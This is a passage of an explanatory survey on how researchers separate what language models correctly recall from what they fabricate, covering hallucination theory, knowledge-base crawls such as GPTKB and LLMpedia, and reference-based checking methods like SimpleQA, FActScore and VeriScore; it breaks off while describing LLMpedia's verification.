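# Separating what a language model correctly recalls from what it makes up

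## What it means to isolate the true part of a model's recall

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict how text continues. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and many of the facts in the text end up encoded in them. Systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini can therefore answer questions without consulting a search engine or a database. Recall is the model's retrieval of a fact stored in its parameters. When a model is asked for everything about a person, a town or a disease, its answer usually mixes recalled facts with guesses and fabrications. A fabrication is a specific claim that the model makes without having stored a corresponding fact. Isolating the true part means sorting the answer claim by claim.

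*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea of querying a language model as if it were a store of facts, according to *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?* (2024). A knowledge base is a structured collection of facts, often written as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). The 2019 paper's test, LAMA (Language Model Analysis), turned such triples into sentences with a gap ("Dante was born in ___") and counted a fact as known if the model predicted the missing word. BERT-large, a 2018 model, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from the Wikidata knowledge base and for 10.5% of facts in a smaller set about births and deaths.

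Those scores are now dated, but two details still matter. A baseline that always gave the most frequent answers for each kind of question reached 22.0% on the Wikidata facts, so a model could get much of BERT's score without storing anything about the individual subject. And BERT's wrong answers were generally of the right type. For example, it ranked Rome narrowly ahead of the correct answer, Florence, as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti.

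### Why inventions read like memories

Rome is a believable mistake, and models seem to learn which birthplaces are believable before they learn who was born where. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. Early in training, the models learned which values occur, such as which cities, and how often. Their performance then plateaued at the best level possible without information about any individual. The models began to link particular names to particular values only after this plateau, and at the same time they began to make overconfident predictions about people who had never appeared in the training data.

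Earlier studies, which Zucchet and colleagues summarise, suggest how models retrieve facts. The network's first attention layer (attention moves information between positions in the text) combines the pieces of a name into one representation. Later feed-forward layers use that representation to look up the information associated with the name. A final attention layer then selects the item that the sentence needs, such as the birthplace. The location of stored facts varies between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found them more concentrated in the attention components of Qwen-based models. When the network has stored nothing about a name, the name still passes through the same layers and the network still produces a next word. The result can be as grammatical and specific as a remembered fact.

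In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. When asked for the title of his dissertation, three other chatbots each gave a different title that was plausible but wrong.

The same authors argue that errors of this kind follow from the statistics of training, even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Their argument compares producing statements with a simpler task, which is sorting an even mixture of valid and erroneous statements into the two groups. For a base model, meaning one that has only learned to predict text, they prove that

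err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is erroneous, and err_iiv is its error rate when someone uses its probabilities to do the sorting ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the sorting task is close to a coin flip, so err_iiv can approach one half. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the second term is small. A well-calibrated model that states such birthdays will therefore get nearly all of them wrong. A model that answers "I don't know" to everything no longer reproduces the distribution of its training text, so its δ is large and the bound doesn't force it to make errors.

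Kalai and colleagues therefore expect a base model to err on at least 20% of birthday facts if 20% of them occur exactly once in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains an earlier proof, also showed that no such statistical pressure applies to facts that tend to appear more than once, or to systematic ones such as arithmetic. Later stages of training could in principle teach a model to abstain, but according to Kalai and colleagues, most benchmarks reward guessing because they give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know".

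Newer models' recall still depends on how much text exists about a subject. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for stock index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models became reliable earliest on closing prices, which are widely written about, and were not fully reliable on lottery numbers for any year. The test is indirect because the researchers could not see the training data and inferred exposure from topic and date. Still, the results fit the theory and suggest that models continue to fabricate, but now mostly on subjects with little written about them.

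### The candidate set and the true subset

The candidate set is all the claims a model states about a domain before any filtering. A claim is one statement that a person can check on its own, such as "Vannevar Bush was born in Everett". The true subset is the claims in the candidate set that are true, whether or not anyone can verify them. Precision is the share of claims, either stated or kept after filtering, that are true. Coverage is the share of the domain's facts that those claims include.

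Suppose a domain has 500 facts. A model lists 400 different claims about it, of which 300 are true. A filter then keeps 250 of those claims, of which 240 are true.

| | Candidate set | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 400 | 250 |
| True claims | 300 | 240 |
| False claims | 100 | 10 |
| Precision | 300/400 = 75% | 240/250 = 96% |
| Coverage | 300/500 = 60% | 240/500 = 48% |

The filter removed 90 of the 100 false claims but also 60 true ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. A stricter filter could keep only one certain claim, reaching 100% precision with 0.2% coverage. No filter could raise coverage above 60%, because 200 of the facts were never in the candidate set. Only better questioning of the model could add them.

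Real candidate sets are messier. In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built one of the largest, called GPTKB. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of that year, for everything it could state about one person, then about every named thing in the answer, and so on, until they had 101 million triples about 2.9 million entities. The record for the cartoonist Jorge Cham has 13 statements, including a birthplace, a university and a website. Most are correct, but the spouse is made up, and that entry has the same form as the others. GPTKB also contains the river Elbe under at least five names. Anyone measuring coverage has to merge such duplicates first, or one fact will count several times.

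The size of GPTKB's true subset is also unknown. In a sample of 1,000 triples, web text supported 31% and contradicted 7%, and most of the rest were plausible but unverifiable. If those verdicts are correct, the true share of the sample is between 31% and 93%. The denominator of coverage, the total number of facts in a domain, is even harder to determine because few domains have a complete list of their facts.

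Models differ in how much coverage they give up for precision by declining to answer. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper from the ACL conference, tested 13 models, mostly from 2024, on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-405B declined 57% of the questions and was right in 73% of the answers it gave. GPT-4o declined 4% and was right in 55%. But GPT-4o answered 53% of all the questions correctly, compared with 32% for Llama. Llama looks better for someone who will act on each answer it gives, and GPT-4o for someone who wants as many facts as possible and can check them.

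### True to the world, or true to the training data

Whether a claim is true and whether it matches the model's training data are separate questions. Writers on hallucination, the usual word for a model's false or baseless output, often treat them as the same. Bang and colleagues use "factuality" for correctness against an established outside source, and reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the text of the request. When a model answers from memory, a hallucination is therefore output that is inconsistent with the training data.

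The paper's main example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers that the Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. By December 2024 this answer is false, since Paris had hosted the Games that summer, but the training data supports it, so it is not a hallucination under the paper's definition. In another example, a model hallucinates when it describes the collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. A hallucination can also be true, when a model with no basis for its answer happens to guess right.

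Researchers disagree about whether factual errors count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues object to two widely cited surveys that count them. Kalai and colleagues, who define hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods", note that their bound also covers the training-data definition, because they assume the training text has no errors, and a wholly true text cannot support a false claim. Real training text contains old news and popular misconceptions, so in practice it can support a false claim, which the two definitions then classify differently.

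What a model's parameters hold can also differ from what was in its training data. GPT-4o's 53% was on questions whose answers were all in Wikipedia, which Bang and colleagues assume most advanced models have trained on. So a model can fail to produce a fact that was in its training text. Bang and colleagues count a wrong answer here as a hallucination, because the model had the opportunity to learn the right one.

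One attraction of the training-data definition, in their account, is that it needs no outside authority on what is true. In practice, though, developers seldom publish their training data, so researchers have to use a stand-in such as Wikipedia. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that well-known question sets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA, fit the distinction poorly because nobody has established that models could have learned all the answers in training.

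An answer belongs in the true subset only if it is true of the world. The Tokyo answer is false, so it doesn't belong, however faithfully the model retrieved it. Whether the model retrieved an answer or made it up still matters, because that determines which remedies can work. A filter that caught every fabrication would let the Tokyo answer through. Asking the model to check itself may not help either. When Davidson and colleagues taught small open models a fact and then retrained them on a changed version, the models gave the new answer to an open question. But when asked to confirm a proposed answer, they could accept both the old and the new.

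### What the true subset is for

One reason to isolate the true part of a model's recall is to audit the model. Hu and colleagues note that ordinary benchmarks test only topics the experimenter has already thought of, whereas an open-ended crawl can find things nobody expected. Their crawl found a lot about art periods and people's hobbies, and a strong tilt towards Americans. An auditor may care about the false claims as much as the true ones, and so needs reliable labels more than a short list of true claims.

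Someone building a knowledge base wants a list of only the correct triples. Hu and colleagues put their cost at $0.0001 per correct triple, against an earlier estimate of $0.01 to $0.15 for existing automated projects and $2 to $6 for manual ones. This comparison makes the model look somewhat cheaper than it is, because it divides the total cost by the estimated number of correct triples and leaves out the cost of identifying them.

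Language models increasingly produce the text that later models learn from. Davidson and colleagues warn that flaws in what models generate and confirm could compound as a result, which gives anyone selecting such text for training a reason to prefer precision over coverage. They also describe language models as becoming the default interface to factual knowledge. An ordinary user of that interface faces the same problem on a smaller scale when deciding whether to rely on a single answer.

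For all of these purposes, the investigator first gets the model to state its claims, because later steps can't recover any it leaves out. The investigator then needs a reference set (a source or labelled answers treated as ground truth) and a human or machine judge to compare each claim with it. Scoring the claims this way measures the quality of the candidate set, though the model may have guessed a correct answer or answered wrongly despite having stored the fact. Most claims in a large set will never be checked against a reference, so the investigator needs a filter score for them. This is a number, computed from the model's answers to repeated questions or from its internal states, that should be higher when a claim is more likely to be true. The investigator must also choose a cut-off below which claims are dropped, ideally with a guarantee about how many false ones remain. Finally,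 the investigator corrects for mistakes in the reference set, which will have caused some true claims to be marked false and some false ones to be marked true.

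## Getting the model to state what it knows about a domain

An investigator can collect a set of candidate statements by asking the model fixed questions, by asking it openly for everything it can state about a subject, or by crawling from one subject to the next, as was done to build GPTKB. Each method misses different facts, and each can lead the model to make things up.

### Fixed questions and open requests

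Fixed questions usually come from an existing collection of facts, as LAMA's gap-filling sentences did. The collection supplies the answers and the total number of facts, which makes scoring easy. Researchers still hold competitions to fill in knowledge base entries from a model's memory, and *REAP* (2026) cites one from this year.

But such questions cover only what the experimenter thought to ask about. Hu and colleagues call this availability bias, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman for people's tendency to judge something to be common when examples come easily to mind. A longer list of questions doesn't help if it comes from the same kind of source. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) compares test sets that range from 18,000 facts to 3.9 million. The largest draws on Wikidata, which has no property for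 hobbies or art styles, according to Hu and colleagues. Their crawl of GPT-4o-mini collected 24,000 statements about hobbies and 84,000 about art styles.

A fixed question can also miss a fact the model has stored. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of code 57.95 in ICD-9-CM, a medical classification. When asked what the code means, a model tuned to follow instructions gave a wrong description, while a model trained to reason worked down through the levels of the classification and reached the right one. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reviews other remedies, including rewording the question and having the model write out relevant knowledge before it answers.

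A direct question may also lead the model to invent an answer. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 marriages that GPT-4.1 had stated from only one partner's side and asked it for the other partner's spouse. It gave the expected name in 9% of cases, gave no answer in 13%, and made up an answer in the rest.

An open request, such as "return all facts that you know" about a person, leaves the choice of topics to the model. The investigator still has to name the person, and a single answer can leave a lot out. When Hu and colleagues sent the same request about the engineer Vannevar Bush 100 times, 52 answers averaged 21 triples and another 32 averaged 38.

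Asking a model to describe its knowledge, rather than to state facts, works badly. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many people it knew, it gave no usable answer, but a crawl of GPT-4.1 returned 1.2 million people. ChatGPT also answered that it knew more men than women. Ghosh and colleagues call this false, because the crawl contains 1.16 people labelled female for each one labelled male. But only about 22% of the people in the crawl have a gender label, and they may not be typical. In the GPT-4o-mini crawl, female labels also outnumbered male ones, but male first names were more common than female ones.

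### The GPTKB crawl, step by step

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier crawler for GPT-3. For a subject such as Alan Turing, the crawler first prompted GPT-3 for the relations that apply, such as "place of birth" or "educated at", and then for the objects of each relation. It worded each relation in several ways and kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it. The prompt also included example questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly, paired with the answer "Don't know". For instance, if GPT-3 named the basketball player Klay Thompson as Bill Clinton's child, the question about Clinton's children could become such an example.

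With these precautions, precision was 82–92% on graphs that extended at most two steps from the starting subject. Cohen and colleagues could not measure coverage, so they reported the number of verified facts. Their method needs several requests for each relation of each subject. Hu and colleagues judged that this would not scale, and GPTKB makes one open request per subject.

The GPTKB crawl begins with a seed entity, Vannevar Bush. The program asks the model for all the facts it knows about him, as triples such as (Vannevar Bush, affiliation, MIT). Hu and colleagues call the relation, here "affiliation", the predicate. The prompt tells the model to return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject.

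The program then selects the objects that are named entities, meaning particular people, places, organisations or works. MIT and Everett, Massachusetts qualify, but dates, web addresses and descriptive phrases do not. Without this step, early crawls strayed into translations and other facts about words. Most software for recognising names is designed for whole sentences and worked poorly on bare labels, so Hu and colleagues used the language model itself to identify the named entities.

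The named entities go into a queue. The crawl is breadth-first, so it covers every entity one step from the seed before any that are two steps away. It reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues stopped it after ten layers, when they had queried the model about 5.8 million entities and received non-empty answers for 2.9 million.

The last stage merges duplicates. The answers contained 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". An algorithm compares the names by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. It merges a relation r into the most similar relation among the more frequent ones if their similarity exceeds

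t(r) = 1.4 · log f(r) / log f_max, with a minimum of 0.75 and a maximum of 0.95

Here f(r) is the number of times relation r occurs, and f_max is the count for the most frequent relation. If f_max is 3 million, a relation that occurs 100 times needs a similarity of 0.75 to merge, and one that occurs 10,000 times needs 0.86, so rare names merge more readily. This step left 567,000 relations.

Hu and colleagues merged duplicate entries only for people. Two entries count as the same person if they share a birth date, their names have an embedding similarity above 0.85, and 30% of their triples are identical. Comparing only people with the same birth date saves time, but the rule misses duplicates when the model gives one person two different birth dates. Duplicate entries for rivers, companies and books remain, so the Elbe appears under several names.

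The crawl took 27 hours and cost $3,500, including trial runs. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with the stronger GPT-4.1, which took 18 days and cost $14,136. Both crawls produced about 100 million triples, but the GPT-4.1 crawl covered 6.1 million entities instead of 2.9 million, so it averaged 16 triples per entity instead of 35.

### Crawling with whole articles

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, applied the same idea to encyclopedia articles because people read models' output as prose. The model proposes six or seven section headings for a subject, then writes a Wikipedia-style article whose links supply the next subjects. Starting again from Vannevar Bush, GPT-5-mini wrote about one million articles, and Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote about 120,000 each. The project cost about $3,500 in API fees.

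Most links lead to subjects the crawl has already covered, and a series of filters keeps only the new ones. The figures are for GPT-5-mini.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Links in the articles | 70.2 million |
| After combining repeated links | 12.5 million |
| After removing spelling variants of known subjects | 2.29 million |
| After removing terms that are not named entities | 1.65 million |
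| After removing duplicates with different names | 1.12 million |
| Added to the queue | 1.06 million |

The spelling filter ignores capitals and punctuation, so "U.S." and "US" count as one subject. The language model then rejects generic terms such as "engineer". The program compares embeddings to find duplicates with different names, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". If the similarity exceeds 0.90, the model reads roughly the first 30 words of each article and decides whether the two subjects are the same. For the University of Oxford alone, 1,814 variant names were merged. Finally, the program removes a few more duplicates that arose when parallel processes proposed the same subject at the same time.

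The GPT-5-mini crawl reached its computing limit before it had followed the links from 83.6% of its subjects. Such limits complicate comparisons between models. Only 7.3% of subjects appear in all three models' first 120,000 articles, and Saeed and Razniewski attribute this to real differences in knowledge. But when DeepSeek's crawl stopped, it had accepted 396,000 subjects, and DeepSeek had written articles on fewer than a third of them. A missing article may therefore mean only that the crawl had not reached the subject.

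### Fabrications that come from the method

Hu and colleagues found that, without guidance on length, models returned similar numbers of triples for every subject, although they should be able to state far more about Einstein than about most people. In the GPTKB prompt, they therefore suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and "like 5 or 10" for less popular ones. In the resulting knowledge base, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most others have close to one of those numbers. This suggests that the model was matching its output to the numbers in the prompt. A model that has stored six facts about a village but produces ten must make up the other four. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with other numbers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

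A crawl can also expand on names the model made up. GPT-4o-mini attached successive numbers to names, producing entities such as Agent 71 and Agent 72. The program can add each new name to its queue and then ask the model for facts about it. Allowing the model to return an empty list limits this problem, but only if the model does so.

Some false claims come from the program that processes the model's answers. Ghosh and colleagues checked triples from the GPT-4.1 crawl until they had 50 that they could not confirm. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. Nine had subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or obscure. The other nine had odd predicates, probably because the program had merged relations with different meanings. One of these triples gives the television series *Connections* the "method" tt0078588, which is its IMDb identifier. The program also merged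 "founder" with "founder of", which can reverse who founded what. The model did not output these claims, so counting them as its errors understates its precision.

Names without context cause similar errors. When the crawl reaches Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the title character in *Hamilton*, it queues only her name, and the model later describes her as a real person. Ghosh and colleagues found more than 4,000 family relations in which a fictional character became a person or the reverse. LLMpedia treats two places called "Dresden" as one if neither name has a qualifier, because the spelling filter discards the second name before the model can compare the articles.

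More reasoning does not reliably reduce errors. In tests on 500 articles per setting, Saeed and Razniewski found that raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from minimal to low increased the share of claims that Wikipedia contradicts from 4.5% to 8.2%. They attribute the increase to added speculative detail. In the medical code example, the model had to recall one specific fact, whereas an article always has room for another detail. With minimal reasoning, having the model write a fact sheet before each article lowered the share to 3.6% and raised generation costs by about a third.

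### Whether a crawl ever ends

A crawl ends by itself when the answers contain no new named entities and the queue runs empty. Neither GPTKB crawl reached that point. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski (2025) tested whether smaller crawls would end by themselves, using ancient Babylon, the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* and the DAX 40 index of German shares. They adapted the GPTKB prompt to tell the model to return nothing for subjects outside the domain.

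GPT-4.1-mini finished all 30 base runs, ten per domain, in two to three hours on average. The runs produced an average of 163 entities for the sitcom and 274 for the share index. They produced many more for Babylon, a domain that some other models never finished.

| Model, on ancient Babylon | Runs that stopped | Average hours | Entities | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 3 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
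| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 1 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 1 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 96 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 96 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 96 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 were still producing triples when the researchers stopped them after 96 hours. Most of this output was fabricated. Llama 4 Scout generated Wikidata-style identifiers, such as Q768509, and produced off-topic triples about Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947. Teuken, a small European model, often broke the output format. It also extended one Babylonian king's name by repeating a syllable, and each version counted as a new entity.

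Whether the crawl stopped also depended on the language of the prompt. With GPT-4.1-mini, it stopped in seven of ten languages but not in Italian, German or French, where the model kept generating near-synonyms. In Italian, for example, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Changing the seed or adding randomness made almost no difference to whether the crawl stopped or how much it produced.

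A crawl that stops may still be inaccurate or incomplete. Giordano and Razniewski did not check whether the triples were true, but they did examine 20 entities that one Babylon run had found and a second apparently had not. Five were in the second run under slightly different names. Ten were missing because the second run had never reached the entities that led to them.

For crawls without a topic limit, the same paper suggests a rule of thumb that a subtopic should be exhausted within about 20 layers. A crawl that stops at layer n has therefore probably finished the subtopics it reached by layer n − 20. GPTKB stopped at layer 10, so the rule can't assure us that any of its subtopics is complete. Narrow subtopics may be complete, since the share index needed only eight layers.

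### Choosing a method

If a list of the domain's subjects exists, such as all the municipalities in a country, making one open request per subject avoids much of the trouble with crawling. Invented entities can't lead to further requests, and the investigator can see which subjects got an empty answer. Adding fixed questions about facts that every subject should have, such as a town's population, makes coverage of those facts measurable. Direct questions can lead the model to guess, so the prompt should include "Don't know" examples like those of Cohen and colleagues.

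A crawl makes more sense when nobody knows in advance which subjects belong to the domain. Limiting it to one topic keeps it cheap. Giordano and Razniewski spent about $80 on OpenAI's models for all their experiments. Their results suggest using English prompts and a model whose crawl of a similar topic has already ended by itself. The crawl still needs a time limit, and long series of near-identical names in the queue are a good reason to stop early. If coverage matters more than precision, the investigator can pool several crawls. The ten Babylon runs together produced 53,320 distinct triples, over four times as many as an average single run, though some differ only in wording.

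Triples are easier to count, compare and merge than articles. Articles show what a reader would get from the model, but the investigator has to split them into claims before checking them. With either format, storing the model's original answers alongside the merged version is worthwhile because it lets the investigator trace a false claim to the model or to the merging.

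## Where the ground truth comes from

The investigator needs a reference to compare the model's claims with. No reference contains every fact, so a reference may support a claim, contradict it, or not settle it. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) designed *FActScore*, their method for evaluating biographies, with this limit in mind. It checks whether a chosen source supports a claim, not whether the claim is universally true, and the source should be one that the eventual users trust.

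The method assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions fairly well, but open debates in history or science do not. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions.

### What each kind of reference can settle

| Reference | Cost | Reach | Typical gap |
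|---|---|---|---|
| Structured knowledge base | Cheap lookups, but matching names takes work | Many subjects, a few facts about each | Kinds of fact the database has no field for |
| Wikipedia | Free text, plus the cost of a judge | Well-known people, places and events | Obscure subjects and minor details |
| Open web search | A fee for each search, plus a judge | The widest | Unreliable pages, and claims that no single page covers |
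| Curated websites | As for web search, plus vetting the sites | Some subjects that Wikipedia lacks | Subjects that no approved site covers |
| Expert annotators | The highest per claim | Whatever a person can look up or already knows | Too slow for large candidate sets |
| Question set with agreed answers | Expensive to build, cheap to reuse | Only the questions in the set | Everything else the model states |
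| Facts planted in training data | Training a model | Every planted fact | No direct evidence about commercial models |

Wikidata, the largest public knowledge base, holds 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities. Its statements have the same form as the triples from a crawl, but Hu and colleagues found only 37% of GPTKB's subjects in it. In the last layer of the crawl, the share was little more than 20%, although web searches confirmed that about 70% of the subjects in that layer exist. More than ten of the 41 triples about Vannevar Bush are missing from Wikidata, including a correct one about his affiliation with the US government and an incorrect one about the number of his children.

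Wikipedia has more detail about each subject, but it too covers only some of what models write about. When Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 random subjects from GPT-5-mini's crawl, Wikipedia had articles on 567 of them. Its gaps are not random, because it has known biases towards men and Western subjects.

Web search can check more claims. To check a GPTKB triple, Hu and colleagues searched for its subject and object together and gave a judge the top five snippets (the short extracts on a results page). This works best when a page states the claim in similar words. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give an example where snippets could not settle whether Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No result mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so deciding would take expertise or a more elaborate search.

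Human annotators can do such research, but it is expensive. Min and colleagues paid freelancers about $4 to check one biography of 26 to 41 claims, or 10 to 15 cents a claim. At that rate, checking GPTKB's 101 million triples would cost more than $10 million. Annotators are also limited by gaps in the sources they consult, which in this case was Wikipedia.

The reference can be complete only when the facts are planted. Zucchet and colleagues invented the biographies in their training data, so they knew every fact in them and knew that the model had been trained on each one. But such texts are far more uniform than real ones. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of how many facts a model can store, based on a synthetic dataset with six triples per entity, and caution that the estimate may not generalise.

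### Why a missing fact is not a false one

Wikidata and Wikipedia are incomplete, so a statement missing from them may be true or false. Database researchers call this the open-world assumption. A flight's passenger list, by contrast, is complete, so anyone missing from it is not on the plane.

An incomplete reference can still refute a claim if the fact can have only one value. If Wikipedia gives a person's birthplace as Florence, a claim that she was born in Rome contradicts it. But a person can have any number of films, awards or hobbies, so a reference that lists three of an actor's films refutes a claim about a fourth only if the list is complete.

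Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked "not supported". The claims came from PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with web search. A sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. For seven others, the annotators had relied on the whole page, often because it lacked something they expected to find. One such claim was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her, which is reasonable evidence against the claim if Wikipedia's cast lists are thorough. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which his page could easily omit even if it is true. A third claim, that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, was on the newspaper's page but not on his, and Min and colleagues counted that verdict as an annotation error.

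Evidence is missing more often for obscure subjects. Saeed and Razniewski sampled 200 subjects at each of several distances from the starting point of GPT-5-mini's crawl. At two steps, 92% of the subjects had Wikipedia articles, and 14% of the claims about the subjects were unverifiable. At six steps, 51% had articles, and 43% of the claims were unverifiable. The share of claims that were refuted stayed at about 1%.

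Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not state more falsehoods as the crawl moves outwards, and that the evidence does not cover everything the model correctly recalls. The figures do not establish this, because they would look much the same if the model fabricated more and the shorter articles on obscure subjects lacked the information to contradict it. In their later paper on the LLMpedia website, they themselves write that the unverifiable claims could be either genuine knowledge or plausible hallucination. The reference is also least useful on subjects with little written about them, which are where models fabricate most.

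The share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% for the best-known people in Min and colleagues' sample to 16% for the most obscure. Everyone in the sample had a Wikipedia page, but obscure people are likely to have shorter ones, so some of the fall may come from true claims that their pages leave out. With only two labels, "supported" and "not supported", these claims cannot be told apart from false ones.

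### How SimpleQA fixed its answers

A question set can avoid the open-world problem if each question has only one correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

A paid annotator, whom OpenAI calls an AI trainer, wrote each question and linked a web page that supports the answer. Each question had to have only one correct answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" fails because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct, so the question has to ask for the city or the company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* has to name the season. Finally, the question had to be answerable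 as of 31 December 2023, to be fair to any model whose training data ends on or before that date.

A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first trainer's answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two different websites. Finally, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the finished questions. After examining the disagreements, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty or had faulty answers. Some of these problems could not be cleanly resolved. For example, two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

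SimpleQA is a dependable reference for a narrow and unusual selection of facts. While writing a question, the trainer saw answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. This filter removed the facts that those models reliably knew, so a low score on SimpleQA does not mean a model gets most ordinary facts wrong. The sources are also narrow, since Wikipedia was among them for about 3,500 questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) attributes this to the trainers' preferences and offers a filtered and corrected set of 1,000 questions.

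SimpleQA also cannot label claims that a model makes without being asked for them. If a crawl produces a statement about someone's hobbies, no question in the set corresponds to it. For open answers, the investigator has to look for evidence for each claim.

### From an article to a list of verdicts

Researchers check a model's text in three steps. A model or person splits the text into claims, a search retrieves evidence, and a judge compares each claim with that evidence. Subject-relation-object triples don't need splitting because each is already a single claim.

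Splitting text into individual claims matters because sentences often mix truth and error. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study averaged 4.4 claims per sentence, and 40% of the sentences contained both supported and unsupported claims. Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, propose the claims, which annotators then corrected. The automatic version of their method uses InstructGPT's claims without correction.

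Small claims can lose the context needed to check them. Song and colleagues found that FActScore's method produced "His notable film credits include The Game", which nobody can check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE, a 2024 method that they also tested, adds a step to replace such vague references and another to remove irrelevant claims, but it still splits text too finely. From one passage it extracted four overlapping claims about Longwood House, ranging from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. A score that counts each claim equally would therefore count the same idea four times.

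Song and colleagues' VeriScore method extracts only claims about a particular event or state, with whatever details of time and place identify it. The model reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace a pronoun with a name. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favours VeriScore, because Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money.

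Some statements cannot be split into separate facts. One model wrote that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A judge could confirm both the victory and the reputation without confirming that the victory strengthened the reputation.

The methods also differ in where they look for evidence and in which verdicts they allow.

| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | LLMpedia |
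|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | All | All, minus those it finds irrelevant | Verifiable ones only | Up to ten verifiable ones per article |
| Evidence | Wikipedia passages | Google Search | Up to ten Google results | A Wikipedia article, or up to three curated web pages |
| Search query | The claim, within Wikipedia | Queries for each claim | The claim itself | The subject's name |
| Verdicts | Supported or not | Supported or not | Three by definition, two in practice | Supported, refuted or unverifiable |

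VeriScore counts a claim as supported only if evidence backs every part of it, and as contradicted if evidence contradicts any part. A claim is inconclusive if some part has no evidence either way, or has evidence on both sides. Annotators applied these definitions to 320 claims and found 176 supported, nine contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, and because models judged less well with three options, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into "unsupported" for their experiments. That label would cover 144 of the annotated claims, but the evidence contradicted only nine of them, so "unsupported" does not mean "false".

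Automated checking can still be expensive. Running VeriScore with OpenAI's models on 400 answers from GPT-4o cost $1,038, or about $2.60 an answer. Song and colleagues therefore trained smaller open models to take over the extraction and judging.

### LLMpedia's two references

Saeed and Razniewski kept all three verdicts when they checked their model-written encyclopedia. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, extracted up to ten claims from an article and judged each one twice, once against the subject's Wikipedia article and once against a selection of other websites.

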